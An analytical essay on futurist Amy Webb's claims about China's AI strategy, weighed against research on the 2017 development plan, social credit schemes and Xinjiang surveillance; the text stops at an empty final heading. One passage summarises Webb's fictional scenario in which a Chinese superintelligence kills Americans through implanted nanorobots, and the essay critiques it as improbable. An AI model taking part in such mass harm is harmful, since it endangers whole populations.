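# Amy Webb on China's AI strategy and the risk of authoritarian AI

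## Webb's case that China's AI threatens democracy

Amy Webb is an American futurist who studies how technologies may develop and advises companies and governments on how to prepare. She began as a technology reporter at *The Wall Street Journal* and then for *Newsweek* in Hong Kong. In 2006 she founded a consultancy, known in 2019 as the Future Today Institute and now as Future Today Strategy Group. She is also an adjunct professor at New York University's business school, where, according to her faculty profile, NYU Stern's *Amy Webb*, she teaches strategic foresight, which means planning for several possible futures at once.

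In March 2019 PublicAffairs published Webb's *The Big Nine*, a book about the nine companies that she believed were deciding the future of artificial intelligence. Six are American: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple, whose initials give her acronym G-MAFIA. The three Chinese companies, which she calls the BAT, are the search company Baidu, the online retailer Alibaba, and Tencent, owner of the messaging and payments app WeChat. Dylan Schleicher's review for Porchlight Books, *The Big Nine*, quotes her definition of "mafia" as "a closed supernetwork of people with similar interests and backgrounds". She does not intend the word as an accusation. When the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked her, in GZERO Media's *Big Brother is Watching You (And You. And You. And You, Too.)*, whether she had considered adding other firms, she answered that these nine hold most of the patents,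 attract the best talent and have the best university partnerships. She left out Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, because she regarded it as a maker of components.

Webb builds her book on the difference between the six American companies, which answer to Wall Street, and the three Chinese companies, which answer to Beijing. She argues that American investors want products quickly and that Washington funds too little basic research to relieve that pressure. In her account, the United States has no national AI strategy, whereas China has a 2017 development plan that aims to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to *The Big Nine*, a review by AI and Faith, a group concerned with religion and technology, Webb thinks all nine companies put speed before safety, the Chinese because of their government and the Americans because of their investors.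 She sees coordination as China's advantage. She told *Fortune* in April 2019, "I think democracy is at stake—I'm not joking", in an interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *In an interview, Professor Amy Webb addresses the significance of the gap* (2019).

### From economic growth to exported control

Webb gives her reasons in *China and the AI Edge*, which the magazine *Nieman Reports* excerpted from the book. Her first reason is economic. In late 2017, she writes, modelling by her institute showed that AI could boost China's economy by 28% by 2035, through automation, better use of capital and the data of a very large population. She gives no method or baseline for the figure. If she means that the economy of 2035 would be 28% larger than it would have been without AI, AI would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth for eighteen years. If she means 28% of the 2017 economy, the gain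 would be a good deal smaller relative to the economy of 2035. She also gives no matching figure for the United States, which her argument needs because AI would enlarge the American economy too, and relative power depends on the difference.

Webb then moves from China's wealth to its influence over the world's money and trade. She writes that China's rise "necessarily unseats other countries" from their positions of power and also weakens democratic ideals worldwide. The first claim is close to arithmetic, at least for shares of trade, because a larger share for China leaves a smaller share for everyone else. The second needs separate support. Democracies have traded with rich autocracies before without becoming less democratic, so China's growth threatens democracy only if Beijing uses its new influence to change how other countries govern themselves. Webb has to show this in the later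 steps of her argument.

Webb also expects AI and economic growth to fund a Chinese military with an advantage over the West. She expects future wars to be fought with code that wrecks economies but leaves cities standing, and on that view a lead in AI is already a military lead. The inference holds if China's armed forces can adopt what its civilian companies develop and the United States, home to six of the nine companies, cannot do the same. As evidence on the American side, Webb cites the Google and Amazon employees who protested against Pentagon contracts.

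Third, Webb argues that the Chinese state is using AI to make its own population obedient. Her main example is the social credit system, which she describes as one national score for each citizen, although it is a set of blacklists, company records and local pilot schemes. She offers this step to readers who are not worried by the economic and military advantages, and it does not depend on her military claims. It does depend on the scoring working roughly as she describes, which means that it covers the whole country, AI does the judging, and the penalties are heavy enough to change how people behave.

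Finally, Webb expects China to export its model to the partners of its Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of building infrastructure abroad. She expects it to draw them in with construction and technology pilots, and to pass on its rules for data and the internet along with the equipment. Economic growth lets China offer loans and a market its partners cannot do without, and it can sell them the systems it uses for control at home. In a 2019 PBS television interview, *Author Amy Webb on Her New Book, "The Big Nine"*, she described how this could affect Americans. If partner countries score their citizens, they may come to score companies as well, and use the scores to set taxes and tariffs. American firms would then have to accept a score or lose the business.

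This step needs the most evidence because it assumes that governments want the system, that it works outside a one-party state, and that those governments depend on Chinese trade enough that refusing it would hurt. On PBS, Webb said that China was already exporting both the technology and the concept. She is more tentative in the excerpt, where the last three paragraphs are almost entirely questions, most of them beginning "what if". The fibre and 5G networks she mentions in interviews are also more Huawei's business than that of the three Chinese companies on her list.

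Webb is also inconsistent about the purpose of social credit. She traces the idea to the work-group rankings of the Mao years and writes that the AI-powered version "promises to keep the Communist Party in power". Some paragraphs later she argues that the national score "isn't about strengthening the Communist Party" but about "exerting total control to shape our global economy". A sympathetic reader could treat the first purpose as a means to the second, but Webb rejects the first outright. The two purposes call for different evidence. Scores and traffic cameras in Chinese cities are evidence of control at home. Only scores that bind foreigners or foreign companies would show an intent to shape the global economy, and Webb raises questions about such scores but gives no examples. A system that served only to keep the Party in power would be grim for Chinese citizens but would not by itself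 endanger democracy elsewhere.

### Three futures to 2069

The book's second part extends the argument fifty years into the future through three scenarios, which differ in what people, mostly Americans, decide to do. Webb's scenarios are stories of plausible futures, extrapolated from present facts and meant to prompt decisions. She explained the three types in a HuffPost interview, *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?*. In the optimistic scenario, people make the best decisions they can today. In the pragmatic one, they see the evidence but keep to the status quo, and in the catastrophic one, they see it and make the worst decisions available.

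ProSPER, a group at Washington University in St. Louis which read the book in 2022, summarised China's part in each of Webb's scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the United States adopts a national strategy and helps to found a Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation, which sets common rules for AI. China eventually runs into economic trouble and has to give up its authoritarian agenda to join. In the pragmatic scenario, the American companies compete for government money and neglect security. China colonises southern Africa and Asia, makes itself economically independent of the West and uses the security holes to break into Western devices. According to a review on Mal Warwick on Books, by 2069 the United States has become the "Digitally Occupied States of America", where Beijing can control banks, transport, light switches and refrigerators.

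The catastrophic scenario begins with American failures. The G-MAFIA companies build their own social credit system, which becomes a digital caste system, and Washington forms no lasting partnership with them. China colonises Latin America, becomes the leading AI power and shuts the West out of its systems. American medicine comes to depend on injected, AI-controlled nanorobots that lengthen life, the world's population passes ten billion, and climate change makes land and resources scarce. China responds by creating an artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Its single purpose, as quoted in AI and Faith's review, is "to exterminate the populations of America and our allies". According to ProSPER's summary, it does this by exploiting flaws in the nanorobots. Webb describes the deaths in the second person, including children going limp in the reader's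 arms.

Webb's catastrophic scenario requires five things: someone builds a superintelligence, China gets there first, the machine keeps obeying its makers, Americans and their allies carry exploitable devices in their bodies, and the Chinese leadership chooses genocide. If each had an even chance of happening, independent of the others, the chance of all five would be about 3%. Nobody knows the real odds, but this illustration shows why added detail makes a story more vivid and less probable. The third condition also fits badly with the rest of the book, because it has the most powerful AI ever built doing exactly what Beijing wants, while the publisher's description warns of AI that will "begin to behave unpredictably".

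Webb's scenarios can still be useful. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers, gives the usual reason for writing scenarios, that they let officials test a policy against a range of futures and look for one that works in several. A scenario can show that a chain of events is internally consistent and where a different decision would have mattered, but it cannot show how likely those events are or provide evidence for its own assumptions. In Webb's three scenarios, American decisions vary while China pursues much the same aims, though economic trouble stops it in the optimistic one. Readers can learn from them what American passivity might lead to if China is as she describes, but they need outside evidence to judge whether that description is accurate.

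Webb accepts part of this. She told HuffPost that it is "mathematically impossible" to predict the future, and told PBS that she wrote the bleakest scenario to change the path of AI's development. In the HuffPost interview, though, she called the pragmatic and catastrophic versions "a lot more likely" than the optimistic one and said that the catastrophic one looked "more and more plausible". She reasoned that China was coordinating its AI policy while other countries each went their own way, and that the United States was antagonising China without trying to build a better relationship. That is a fair reason to doubt the optimistic scenario, which depends on cooperation, but it gives very little reason to expect extermination.

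### How reviewers received the book

Much of the press coverage of Webb's *The Big Nine* was favorable. The *Financial Times* praised its "clear, jargon-free view of the power and potential of AI" but said it reads at times like a thriller with a bleak ending. NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb's book, "The Big Nine," is reviewed* (2019) reprints these comments. Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence* calls the forecasts "unsettlingly plausible" and the closing call to action somewhat perfunctory.

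VentureBeat's reviewer liked the scenarios as an exercise and preferred them to predictions, but thought that some, especially in the worst case, "begin to sound more like science fiction". He had also expected to learn how each of the nine companies might develop, but found that the book makes little attempt to fit Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent into any of its futures. Instead, it follows the Chinese government as it builds a new Silk Road and spreads devices that collect data and control people. This is a real gap in a book named after nine companies, because Webb's comparison of the two countries depends on what the three Chinese companies do for the state.

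Other readers objected to Webb's contrast between American and Chinese companies. HuffPost's interviewer noted that the two groups are not fully separate, since Apple, one of the six American companies, had agreed to store its Chinese customers' cloud data with a state-owned Chinese firm, and that readers from other countries can only choose between the two. ProSPER's members thought Webb very forgiving of the American companies and too hard on the Chinese ones. They said her optimistic scenario, in which nearly everyone entrusts a lifelong personal data record to the nine companies, resembled the social credit system she condemns. When Bremmer suggested to Webb that what was happening in the United States was very similar to Chinese social credit, she agreed, but said it was "just not as codified."

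Webb is deliberately lenient towards all nine companies. She writes that they "aren't the villains in this story" and are "our best hope for the future", a passage that several reviewers quote. She told HuffPost that the Chinese companies, like the American ones, have grand ambitions and want to improve people's lives, but that no company can function in China without going along with Beijing. Her criticism of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent is therefore about who controls them. When PBS's Hari Sreenivasan asked whether the Chinese companies were part of a larger geopolitical strategy, she replied that "nothing on paper would affirm that", but that from her vantage point it was exactly what was happening.

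## The 2017 development plan and how far Beijing directs its technology companies

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the development plan on 20 July 2017. It is the closest written document to the strategy Webb describes. Four specialists on Chinese technology policy translated it into English within two weeks, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan covers topics from brain science to smart fisheries, and Webb and her critics can both find support in it.

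### What the State Council asked for

The State Council set targets for three dates:

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

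At about seven yuan to the dollar, the core industry would grow from roughly $21 billion to nearly $150 billion, or by about 21% a year for a decade. The plan acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips, enough top researchers and major original results in basic theory. It listed speech and image recognition, "massive data resources" and a large home market among the country's strengths.

In its passages on social governance, the Chinese term for managing society, the 2017 development plan calls for AI in hospitals, schools, courts and care for the elderly. It also calls for video analysis and biometric identification for the police, and for systems that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". Webb quotes the neighbouring lines about maintaining social stability and ties them directly to the social credit system, which the plan mentions much later, in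 a sentence about blockchain.

The State Council assigned a high-level Party and government group on science reform to coordinate the plan, and a new office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology to run it day to day. The plan is less specific about who would build the technology. One of its principles invokes the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". Another, headed "Market-Dominant", lets companies choose the technical route and limits government to planning, support and regulation. The dispute over Webb's account is largely about which principle describes what happened.

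### Webb's reading and the data advantage

Webb takes the first view in *China Is Leading in Artificial Intelligence*, an op-ed in the September 2018 issue of the business magazine *Inc.* She describes a well-funded and "highly organized" plan by business and government that includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. She expects the plan to last because China abolished presidential term limits in March 2018, allowing Xi Jinping to stay in power for life. She wants Washington to coordinate better with American companies, but not to copy China's model.

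Her main reason for expecting China to win is data. The three companies could draw on data from almost 1.4 billion citizens without the privacy rules common elsewhere, and American start-ups would have to hand over business data to enter the Chinese market. "If data is the new oil, China is the new OPEC," she writes. Her example is Zoloz, a face-recognition start-up from Kansas City that Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant bought in 2016 for an estimated $100 million. Zoloz became part of Ant's payment service and gained access to hundreds of millions of users. The deal shows what an American start-up could gain from Chinese data, but it doesn't show American data going to China.

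A deeper problem with the OPEC comparison is that data is far less interchangeable than oil. Oil exporters have power because buyers everywhere need much the same product and sellers can withhold it. A year before Webb's op-ed, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the plan's translators, wrote that language, culture and geography limit the usefulness of much data (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*). They concluded that a company with unmatched Chinese-language software could not necessarily sell the same service in other languages.

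Data may well have helped Chinese companies dominate world markets in facial recognition by the early 2020s, but it did not give them a similar lead in language models. Beijing has also not finished gathering data into one supply. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert responses to the newest five-year plan, calls a national data market "a longstanding ambition". The United States did manage to restrict another input, advanced chips, by tightening its export controls in October 2022. China's planners had listed chips among the country's weaknesses five years earlier.

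### How a plan reaches a company

Webb's op-ed leaves out the steps between a State Council document and a working product. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, describes many of them in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). He contrasts AI with high-speed rail, which central officials designed and state-owned companies largely built. In the English text of the AI plan, he counted 530 words of headline objectives and 6,704 words of tasks, which list hundreds of desired breakthroughs and applications. He calls this a "wish list". Ministries add detail, as the industry ministry did in December 2017 with a three-year programme, but local officials do most of the work.

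The Party promotes those officials partly on results, and AI gave them a new way to stand out. They can subsidise companies, buy AI products or host trials. Sheehan's examples include a Beijing district police bureau that spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people through security cameras, and a Nanjing development zone that put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered each arriving company 5 million yuan for research. He expected tens of billions of dollars of waste and corruption, and thought Beijing accepted this as a cost.

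Much of the public money now moves through guidance funds, which invest state capital in industries that Beijing favours. Leia Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts their total commitments at 7.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2024. That figure includes infrastructure and money promised but not yet paid in. AI-related companies received nearly a quarter of the funds' capital between 2000 and 2023. A national fund typically invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller ones that private investors often run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, so investments meant to produce a return in fifteen or twenty years come under pressure to show one in three to five.

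Beijing also gave some companies a formal role when the science ministry named a "national team" of four, including Webb's three. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues write in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (2020) that Baidu was to concentrate on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities and Tencent on computer vision for medical diagnosis. In return, such companies get preference in public contracts, easier finance and sometimes protection of their market share. This arrangement is the best evidence for Webb's claim that the three companies belong to the plan. But all the chosen companies were soon working on smart cities, Alibaba's assigned field, and they were already successful before they were chosen. Triolo and a co-author noted in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government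 set targets.

### The case against a command system

In *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, Jinghan Zeng (2020) quotes Webb's claim that Beijing is developing AI in "a coordinated attempt to create a new world order" and calls such views mistaken. In Zeng's account, local governments and companies compete for money and talent with little thought for geopolitics, and the State Council's plan adopted nationally what provinces were already doing. Fourteen provinces had issued twenty AI plans in 2015 and 2016. In Beijing, four agencies were fighting over who should run AI policy.

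By Zeng's count, eleven provincial-level governments promised core AI industries worth a combined 344 billion yuan by 2020, more than double the State Council's goal for the whole country. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, put the total of local targets at 429 billion in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta. One widely cited estimate put the industry's actual size at 57 billion yuan in 2019. The inflated targets suggest that local officials were bidding for attention and subsidies rather than carrying out assigned shares of a central plan. Companies responded by relabelling ordinary products as AI. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that 90% or even 99% of China's AI companies were fake, though that range is too loose to treat as a measurement.

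The order of events is weaker evidence than Zeng suggests. Zeng's example of a province moving first is Guangdong's February 2016 plan for intelligent manufacturing. But the central government had issued its own manufacturing strategy, *Made in China 2025*, the year before, so Guangdong may have been responding to it. Zeng also writes that geopolitical factors are "largely irrelevant" but later that geopolitical thinking "has clearly shaped" the AI strategy. The second statement is easier to defend, since Xi has described AI as a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition.

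Not all of Webb's critics go as far as Zeng. Rogier Creemers, who compared the plan to a list for Santa, also warned against dismissing it, because officials had spent political capital on it. Sheehan thought that Beijing directed chip and military projects much more closely than the rest, and that the scattered local projects "all push in the same direction". Officials' selfish motives make it doubtful that Beijing can choose a result and order it, but they do not show that the programme will fail, since a mayor who buys cameras to win promotion still adds to China's AI industry.

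John Artman, then editor in chief of the technology news site TechNode, objected more to Webb's estimate of China's strength in AI than to her account of the state. Responding to her institute's 2019 trend report, which said that China was on track to become "the world's unchallenged AI hegemon", he accused her of mixing "the worst of China boosterism with shrill anti-China jingoism". He wrote that China published far more AI papers than the United States, but that its 2015 lead in citations disappeared when self-citations were excluded, and that between 2012 and 2017 it had more papers retracted for faked peer review than any other country. He added that China's schools and poorer inland provinces were ill prepared for AI.

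Artman was right that counts of papers and announcements had inflated foreign estimates. His charge of bias is less convincing. He objects to Webb's remark that nobody knew whether the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre would bring "protest or apathy" because he thinks it presumes a reaction, but the word "apathy" allows for there being none. Chinese companies have since built models close to the best in the world, which readers who accepted his doubts about Chinese research would not have expected.

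### Ant, Alibaba and DeepSeek

The regulatory campaign that began in November 2020 was a hard test of both accounts. That month, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant, the buyer of Zoloz, at the last minute. In 2021 they fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for anticompetitive conduct. They also opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and state bodies took board seats at some technology companies. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) attribute the campaign to Xi's wish for political control, his drive against inequality in the technology sector, and a belief among officials that China had caught up in AI and could withstand the disruption.

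The crackdown supports Webb's view that no company can function in China without going along with Beijing. Zeng's article describes a central state with "restricted discretion" over the AI economy, but it is dated December 2020, when that state was humbling the country's best-known entrepreneur. The crackdown is harder to reconcile with the partnership Webb describes in her op-ed, because Beijing was punishing a member of its national team for reasons that had little to do with leading the world in AI. Wang lists the crackdown among the causes of a collapse in private investment, and by 2024 Chinese venture capital funds were raising less than in almost any year of the previous decade.

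Xi's long tenure also did not produce the steady policy that Webb expected. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods: light regulation, a crackdown, a looser phase, and the present uncertainty. The looser phase came after OpenAI's ChatGPT showed in late 2022 that China had fallen behind, and during it companies could push back. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed holding developers of generative AI to a practically impossible standard of truth and accuracy. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the version issued that July was milder.

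DeepSeek is harder for either side to explain. It was a little-known start-up connected to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, when it released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 soon afterwards. Singer and Sheehan judge R1 comparable to the most advanced American models and say that China's leaders seemed surprised. DeepSeek was not one of Webb's three companies or a member of the national team, and its origin in a hedge fund doesn't seem to fit the pattern of local subsidies and public contracts that Sheehan described in 2018.

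The state took a close interest in DeepSeek after it succeeded. Provincial officials reportedly began to screen its investors and told recruiters to leave its staff alone, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports. The government showed with both Ant and DeepSeek that it could restrict a company that had already become important, and a regulator needed only one order to stop Ant's listing. It has shown much less ability to choose beforehand which company will make the next advance, because building a leading model takes researchers, chips and luck.

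### From leading the world to spreading AI at home

Beijing's recent plans put more weight on using AI than on inventing it. Its AI+ initiative aims to bring AI into industry, consumption, public services and government. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that others could use to raise money and start projects. The north-eastern province of Liaoning responded by setting a goal of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. The State Council then issued fuller instructions to every provincial government and ministry, which CSET translated as *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The main targets are for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Such targets could reward the relabelling that Zeng described,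 since a local government can raise its figure by counting more devices as smart.

The emphasis on adoption addresses a real weakness. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that debates about Chinese AI focus too much on inventions and too little on whether ordinary businesses adopt them. He finds China well behind on adoption, citing its limited use of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and shortage of skilled workers. If he is right, Webb focused too much on invention, because the economic and military gains she expects also depend on how widely a country uses AI.

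The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China published in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, goes further. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. It mentions general-purpose AI only as something to explore. Triolo says that China's five-year plans long ago became "high-level guidance", and Charles Sun of Yale describes how such guidance influences companies. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in public purchasing, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs at some data centres that use Chinese chips. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public contracts in effect require it.

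Companies that respond in this way are following their own interests, as Webb's critics maintain, but Beijing has set the incentives. In some areas it is also taking back decisions. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the new plan as restoring central authority over where data centres go, after local governments built them without regard to demand. Adam Bartley argues more generally that the older picture of a fragmented Chinese state is becoming less accurate as the Party comes to treat AI as a matter of national security. The "wish list" description was a good one in 2018, but it probably understates Beijing's control over chips, computing power and leading researchers in 2026.

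### Webb's forecast in late 2026

Webb's op-ed gives no deadline for Chinese leadership in AI, though people often attach a ten-year one to her forecast. She wrote that within a decade all technologies would in some way touch AI, and separately that China was "poised to become its undisputed global leader". Pressman and Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, report that Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, forecast that month that China would overtake the United States within ten years. Webb had made a bolder forecast earlier in 2018. According to Pandaily's *The Rise of China's AI*, her trend report for that year said that China would dominate the field in 2018. China did not dominate it that year, and four years later ChatGPT caught Chinese developers unprepared.

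By December 2026 China is a leading AI power but far from the undisputed leader. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Of those three developers, only Google was on Webb's list of nine. OpenAI existed when she wrote, but Anthropic did not. Microsoft later became a major backer of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google became major backers of Anthropic, so the American companies she chose kept much of their influence through money and computing power. Webb's list of three Chinese companies has held up less well. Wang names eight Chinese developers whose models are finding customers abroad, and only Alibaba and Tencent were on Webb's list.

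China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Wang reports that in March 2026 Chinese models overtook American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with about 41% of downloads. Downloads reflect popularity and price as well as quality, and a price war among Chinese developers had cut the cost of using their models by more than 90%. Sun thinks giving models away makes commercial sense for a company like DeepSeek when computing power is scarce. Chinese companies have gained users in this part of the market by giving their models away, whereas Webb had expected China to gain influence as OPEC did, by controlling something everyone else needed.

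## Social credit, police surveillance and their spread through the Belt and Road

Webb's main evidence that China uses AI to make people obedient comes from Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province. In Webb's account, each of its 740,000 adults starts with 1,000 points and is graded from A+++ to D based on their total. A "heroic act" might earn someone 30 points, while running a traffic light loses them 5. She writes that these grades determine how freely people can move around, and that the scheme "has already proven that AI works".

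### How Rongcheng kept score

Webb's numbers match those that the journalist Simina Mistreanu (2018) reported from the city in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*, eleven months before Webb's book appeared. Webb leaves out Mistreanu's findings that about 90% of residents had an A and that many learned they had a score only when they needed it for a home loan or a government job. She also omits that an office of eight people ran the scheme, and that its deputy director said every change in points had to rest on official documents. Webb's own example of a penalty for a C is having to pay a deposit on a public bike, which is much less severe than losing the freedom to move around.

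People did much of the recording by hand. In *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, Nectar Gan followed a 52-year-old "information gatherer" who walked around a Rongcheng village with pen and paper. The gatherer gave a neighbour two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, and another 30 for donating a television. The village committee gave high scorers extra rice, cooking oil and cash.

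Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas's study of a similar scheme in a county-level city they call Meritown. Meritown's 2019 regulation has 124 rules that reward good behaviour and 265 that punish bad behaviour. Traffic police and banks supply some of the data, and neighbourhood committee staff report everyday conduct such as how people dispose of rubbish. Top scorers get discounts on heating, while people graded D face police monitoring. About two thirds of the offences already broke some law or regulation, but roughly 90 did not. Political offences make up the largest share of the most severe offences, and most political offences consist of petitioning the local government, which is legal. Officials can punish petitioners under these rules without any AI, so the lack of advanced technology is only partly reassuring.

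It is less clear that the scores changed how people behave, as Webb's argument requires. Mistreanu saw drivers in Rongcheng stop for pedestrians, which she had not seen in any other Chinese city, and one driver told her he had started doing so for fear of losing points. Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*, found much less effect in another model city, which they call City Z. Officials there had rated 6.9 million adults on 189 indicators, but most residents the researchers met did not know about the ratings. Good scores supposedly earned a 20% discount on the subway, but anyone could get the same discount through the city's phone app. One official said that dividing people into levels would "definitely cause protests". The researchers concluded that City Z had not yet given out any rewards or penalties, and suspected that officials had rigged the scores to satisfy their superiors.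 They interviewed only 23 people, but the officials among them had little reason to play down their own programme.

Beijing later restricted the local schemes. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, central authorities banned punishments for low scores and minor offences. Participation became voluntary, and the schemes came to resemble airline loyalty programmes. Weihai, the city that administers Rongcheng, dropped the kind of penalty Webb uses as her example, leaving jaywalking, red lights and parking fees out of its scoring.

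The schemes still exist, though. In *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, Chen and Grossklags counted 56 in 2024, about one for every twelve Chinese cities. Hangzhou's had grown from under two million users to more than five million. Chen and Grossklags consider the schemes more intrusive than MERICS does. They also class participation as mandatory, but a scheme with registered users, such as Hangzhou's, looks more voluntary.

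### What the national system consists of

The State Council's 2014 outline grouped the blacklists, company records, city pilots and financial credit reports under one name. MERICS counted 47 institutions involved in the system, which mainly targets companies. When an agency blacklists a person or company for a serious offence, other agencies add penalties. In 28 model cities, officials had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries were for people who could pay a loan or court-ordered fine but refused to.

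China does not combine these records into a single score for each citizen. Vincent Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls that idea "more bogeyman than reality". Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, pointed out in a debate hosted by the European University Institute that neither the founding plan nor any other high-level document on social credit mentions such a score. A single score would also require agencies to pool their data, and many do not. *Social Credit*, von Blomberg's (2023) review of Brussee's book on the subject, describes agencies that interpret the plan to suit their own interests and a hierarchy that obstructs data sharing. MERICS found that agencies passed only 10% to 25% of the records in various sector blacklists to the central databases, and that some cities relied on little more than Excel sheets.

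Webb's claim that China has a national score, which AI systems use to make decisions about people's lives, is therefore wrong. Her claims about the penalties are better supported. People on the courts' blacklist cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets, and Tsai and colleagues report that their children cannot attend private schools. The investigative journalist Liu Hu was put on the list after he lost a defamation case and paid the fine into the wrong account. He paid again, but still couldn't get off the list when Mistreanu spoke to him.

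Officials can also use blacklists against dissent. In Inner Mongolia they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had made a Mandarin curriculum compulsory. The city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient.

Webb also suggests that Alibaba's Zhima Credit secretly belongs to the state system, writing that it "hasn't publicly disclosed" its membership. Zhima is an optional service in the payment app Alipay that rates users on such things as spending and friends. Its general manager had publicly denied that it was part of the state system, telling Mistreanu that Zhima was not a pilot for social credit and gave the government no data without users' consent. A company's denial is weak evidence, but MERICS also found that officials had considered including technology companies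 and then excluded them for fear of a backlash.

Zhima did have links with the state. It incorporated the courts' blacklist, and Rongcheng agreed to let residents with high Zhima scores borrow library books without a deposit. In 2021 regulators tightened control over private credit scoring. According to Caixin's *In Depth* (2021), new rules brought unlicensed credit businesses under supervision by having them work with licensed ones.

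In March 2025 the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council issued the newest central policy, *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025). It allows local governments to evaluate individuals as a reference for rewards, but bars them from using private information or anything unrelated to credit. Penalties that reduce a person's rights now need a basis in law or formal regulations. But the policy also expands the system by adding blacklists for the internet, property and job markets, and by calling for credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online publishers. That supervision could give officials another way to punish speech.

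Much of the later work on social credit concerns companies. New rules on how they can clear their credit records took effect on 1 April 2026, according to CMS's *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism* (2025), and the State Council's General Office has issued a plan for evaluating companies' credit more comprehensively. In January 2026, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the long-planned national law as not enacted.

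### Police systems and the Xinjiang platform

The police have far more invasive systems than social credit, and MERICS reports that these have advanced rapidly with fewer limits. Webb gives two of the most important a sentence each. One is the Police Cloud, which she describes as a system for tracking people with mental illness, critics of the government and ethnic minorities. Human Rights Watch had reported much the same in *Police 'Big Data' Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017), using police tenders and official reports. Provincial forces were combining their own files with data such as medical histories and delivery records, and linking it to national identity numbers. Tenders show what the police wanted, but they are weaker evidence of what the finished systems could do.

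The evidence on Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform is stronger because Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officers used with it. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), its researchers worked with a security firm to reverse engineer the app and found that it directed officers to collect data on 36 types of people and to investigate such things as unusually high electricity use. Webb's description of the platform as detecting "pattern deviations, such as jaywalking" greatly understates this. According to a leaked official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in *China Cables* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to internment camps, which they called education and training, and criminally detained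 another 706.

Xinjiang supports Webb's warning about control through data better than anything in Rongcheng does, but it is weaker evidence about advanced AI. Many of the app's triggers were simple rules, such as an alert when the person driving a car was not its registered owner, and officers gathered much of the information in person.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the economists used changes in the weather, since people protest more when the weather is good. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than it did elsewhere. Companies that won such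 contracts also produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers.

The use of weather makes it less likely that quieter places just happened to buy more cameras. But the economists could count only protests that reached the news. If the same local governments also became better at suppressing reports, the true fall in unrest would be smaller than the study measured. The study supports a version of Webb's argument in which the state's demand for control helps its AI industry grow, even without a citizen score.

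In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts told Rory Truex that AI could also make surveillance less dependent on officials who have their own motives. But she added, citing work by Eddie Yang, that censorship and self-censorship leave AI systems with few examples of dissent to learn from, so they may fail in a crisis, when people suddenly start saying what they had kept to themselves.

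### Who buys Chinese surveillance technology

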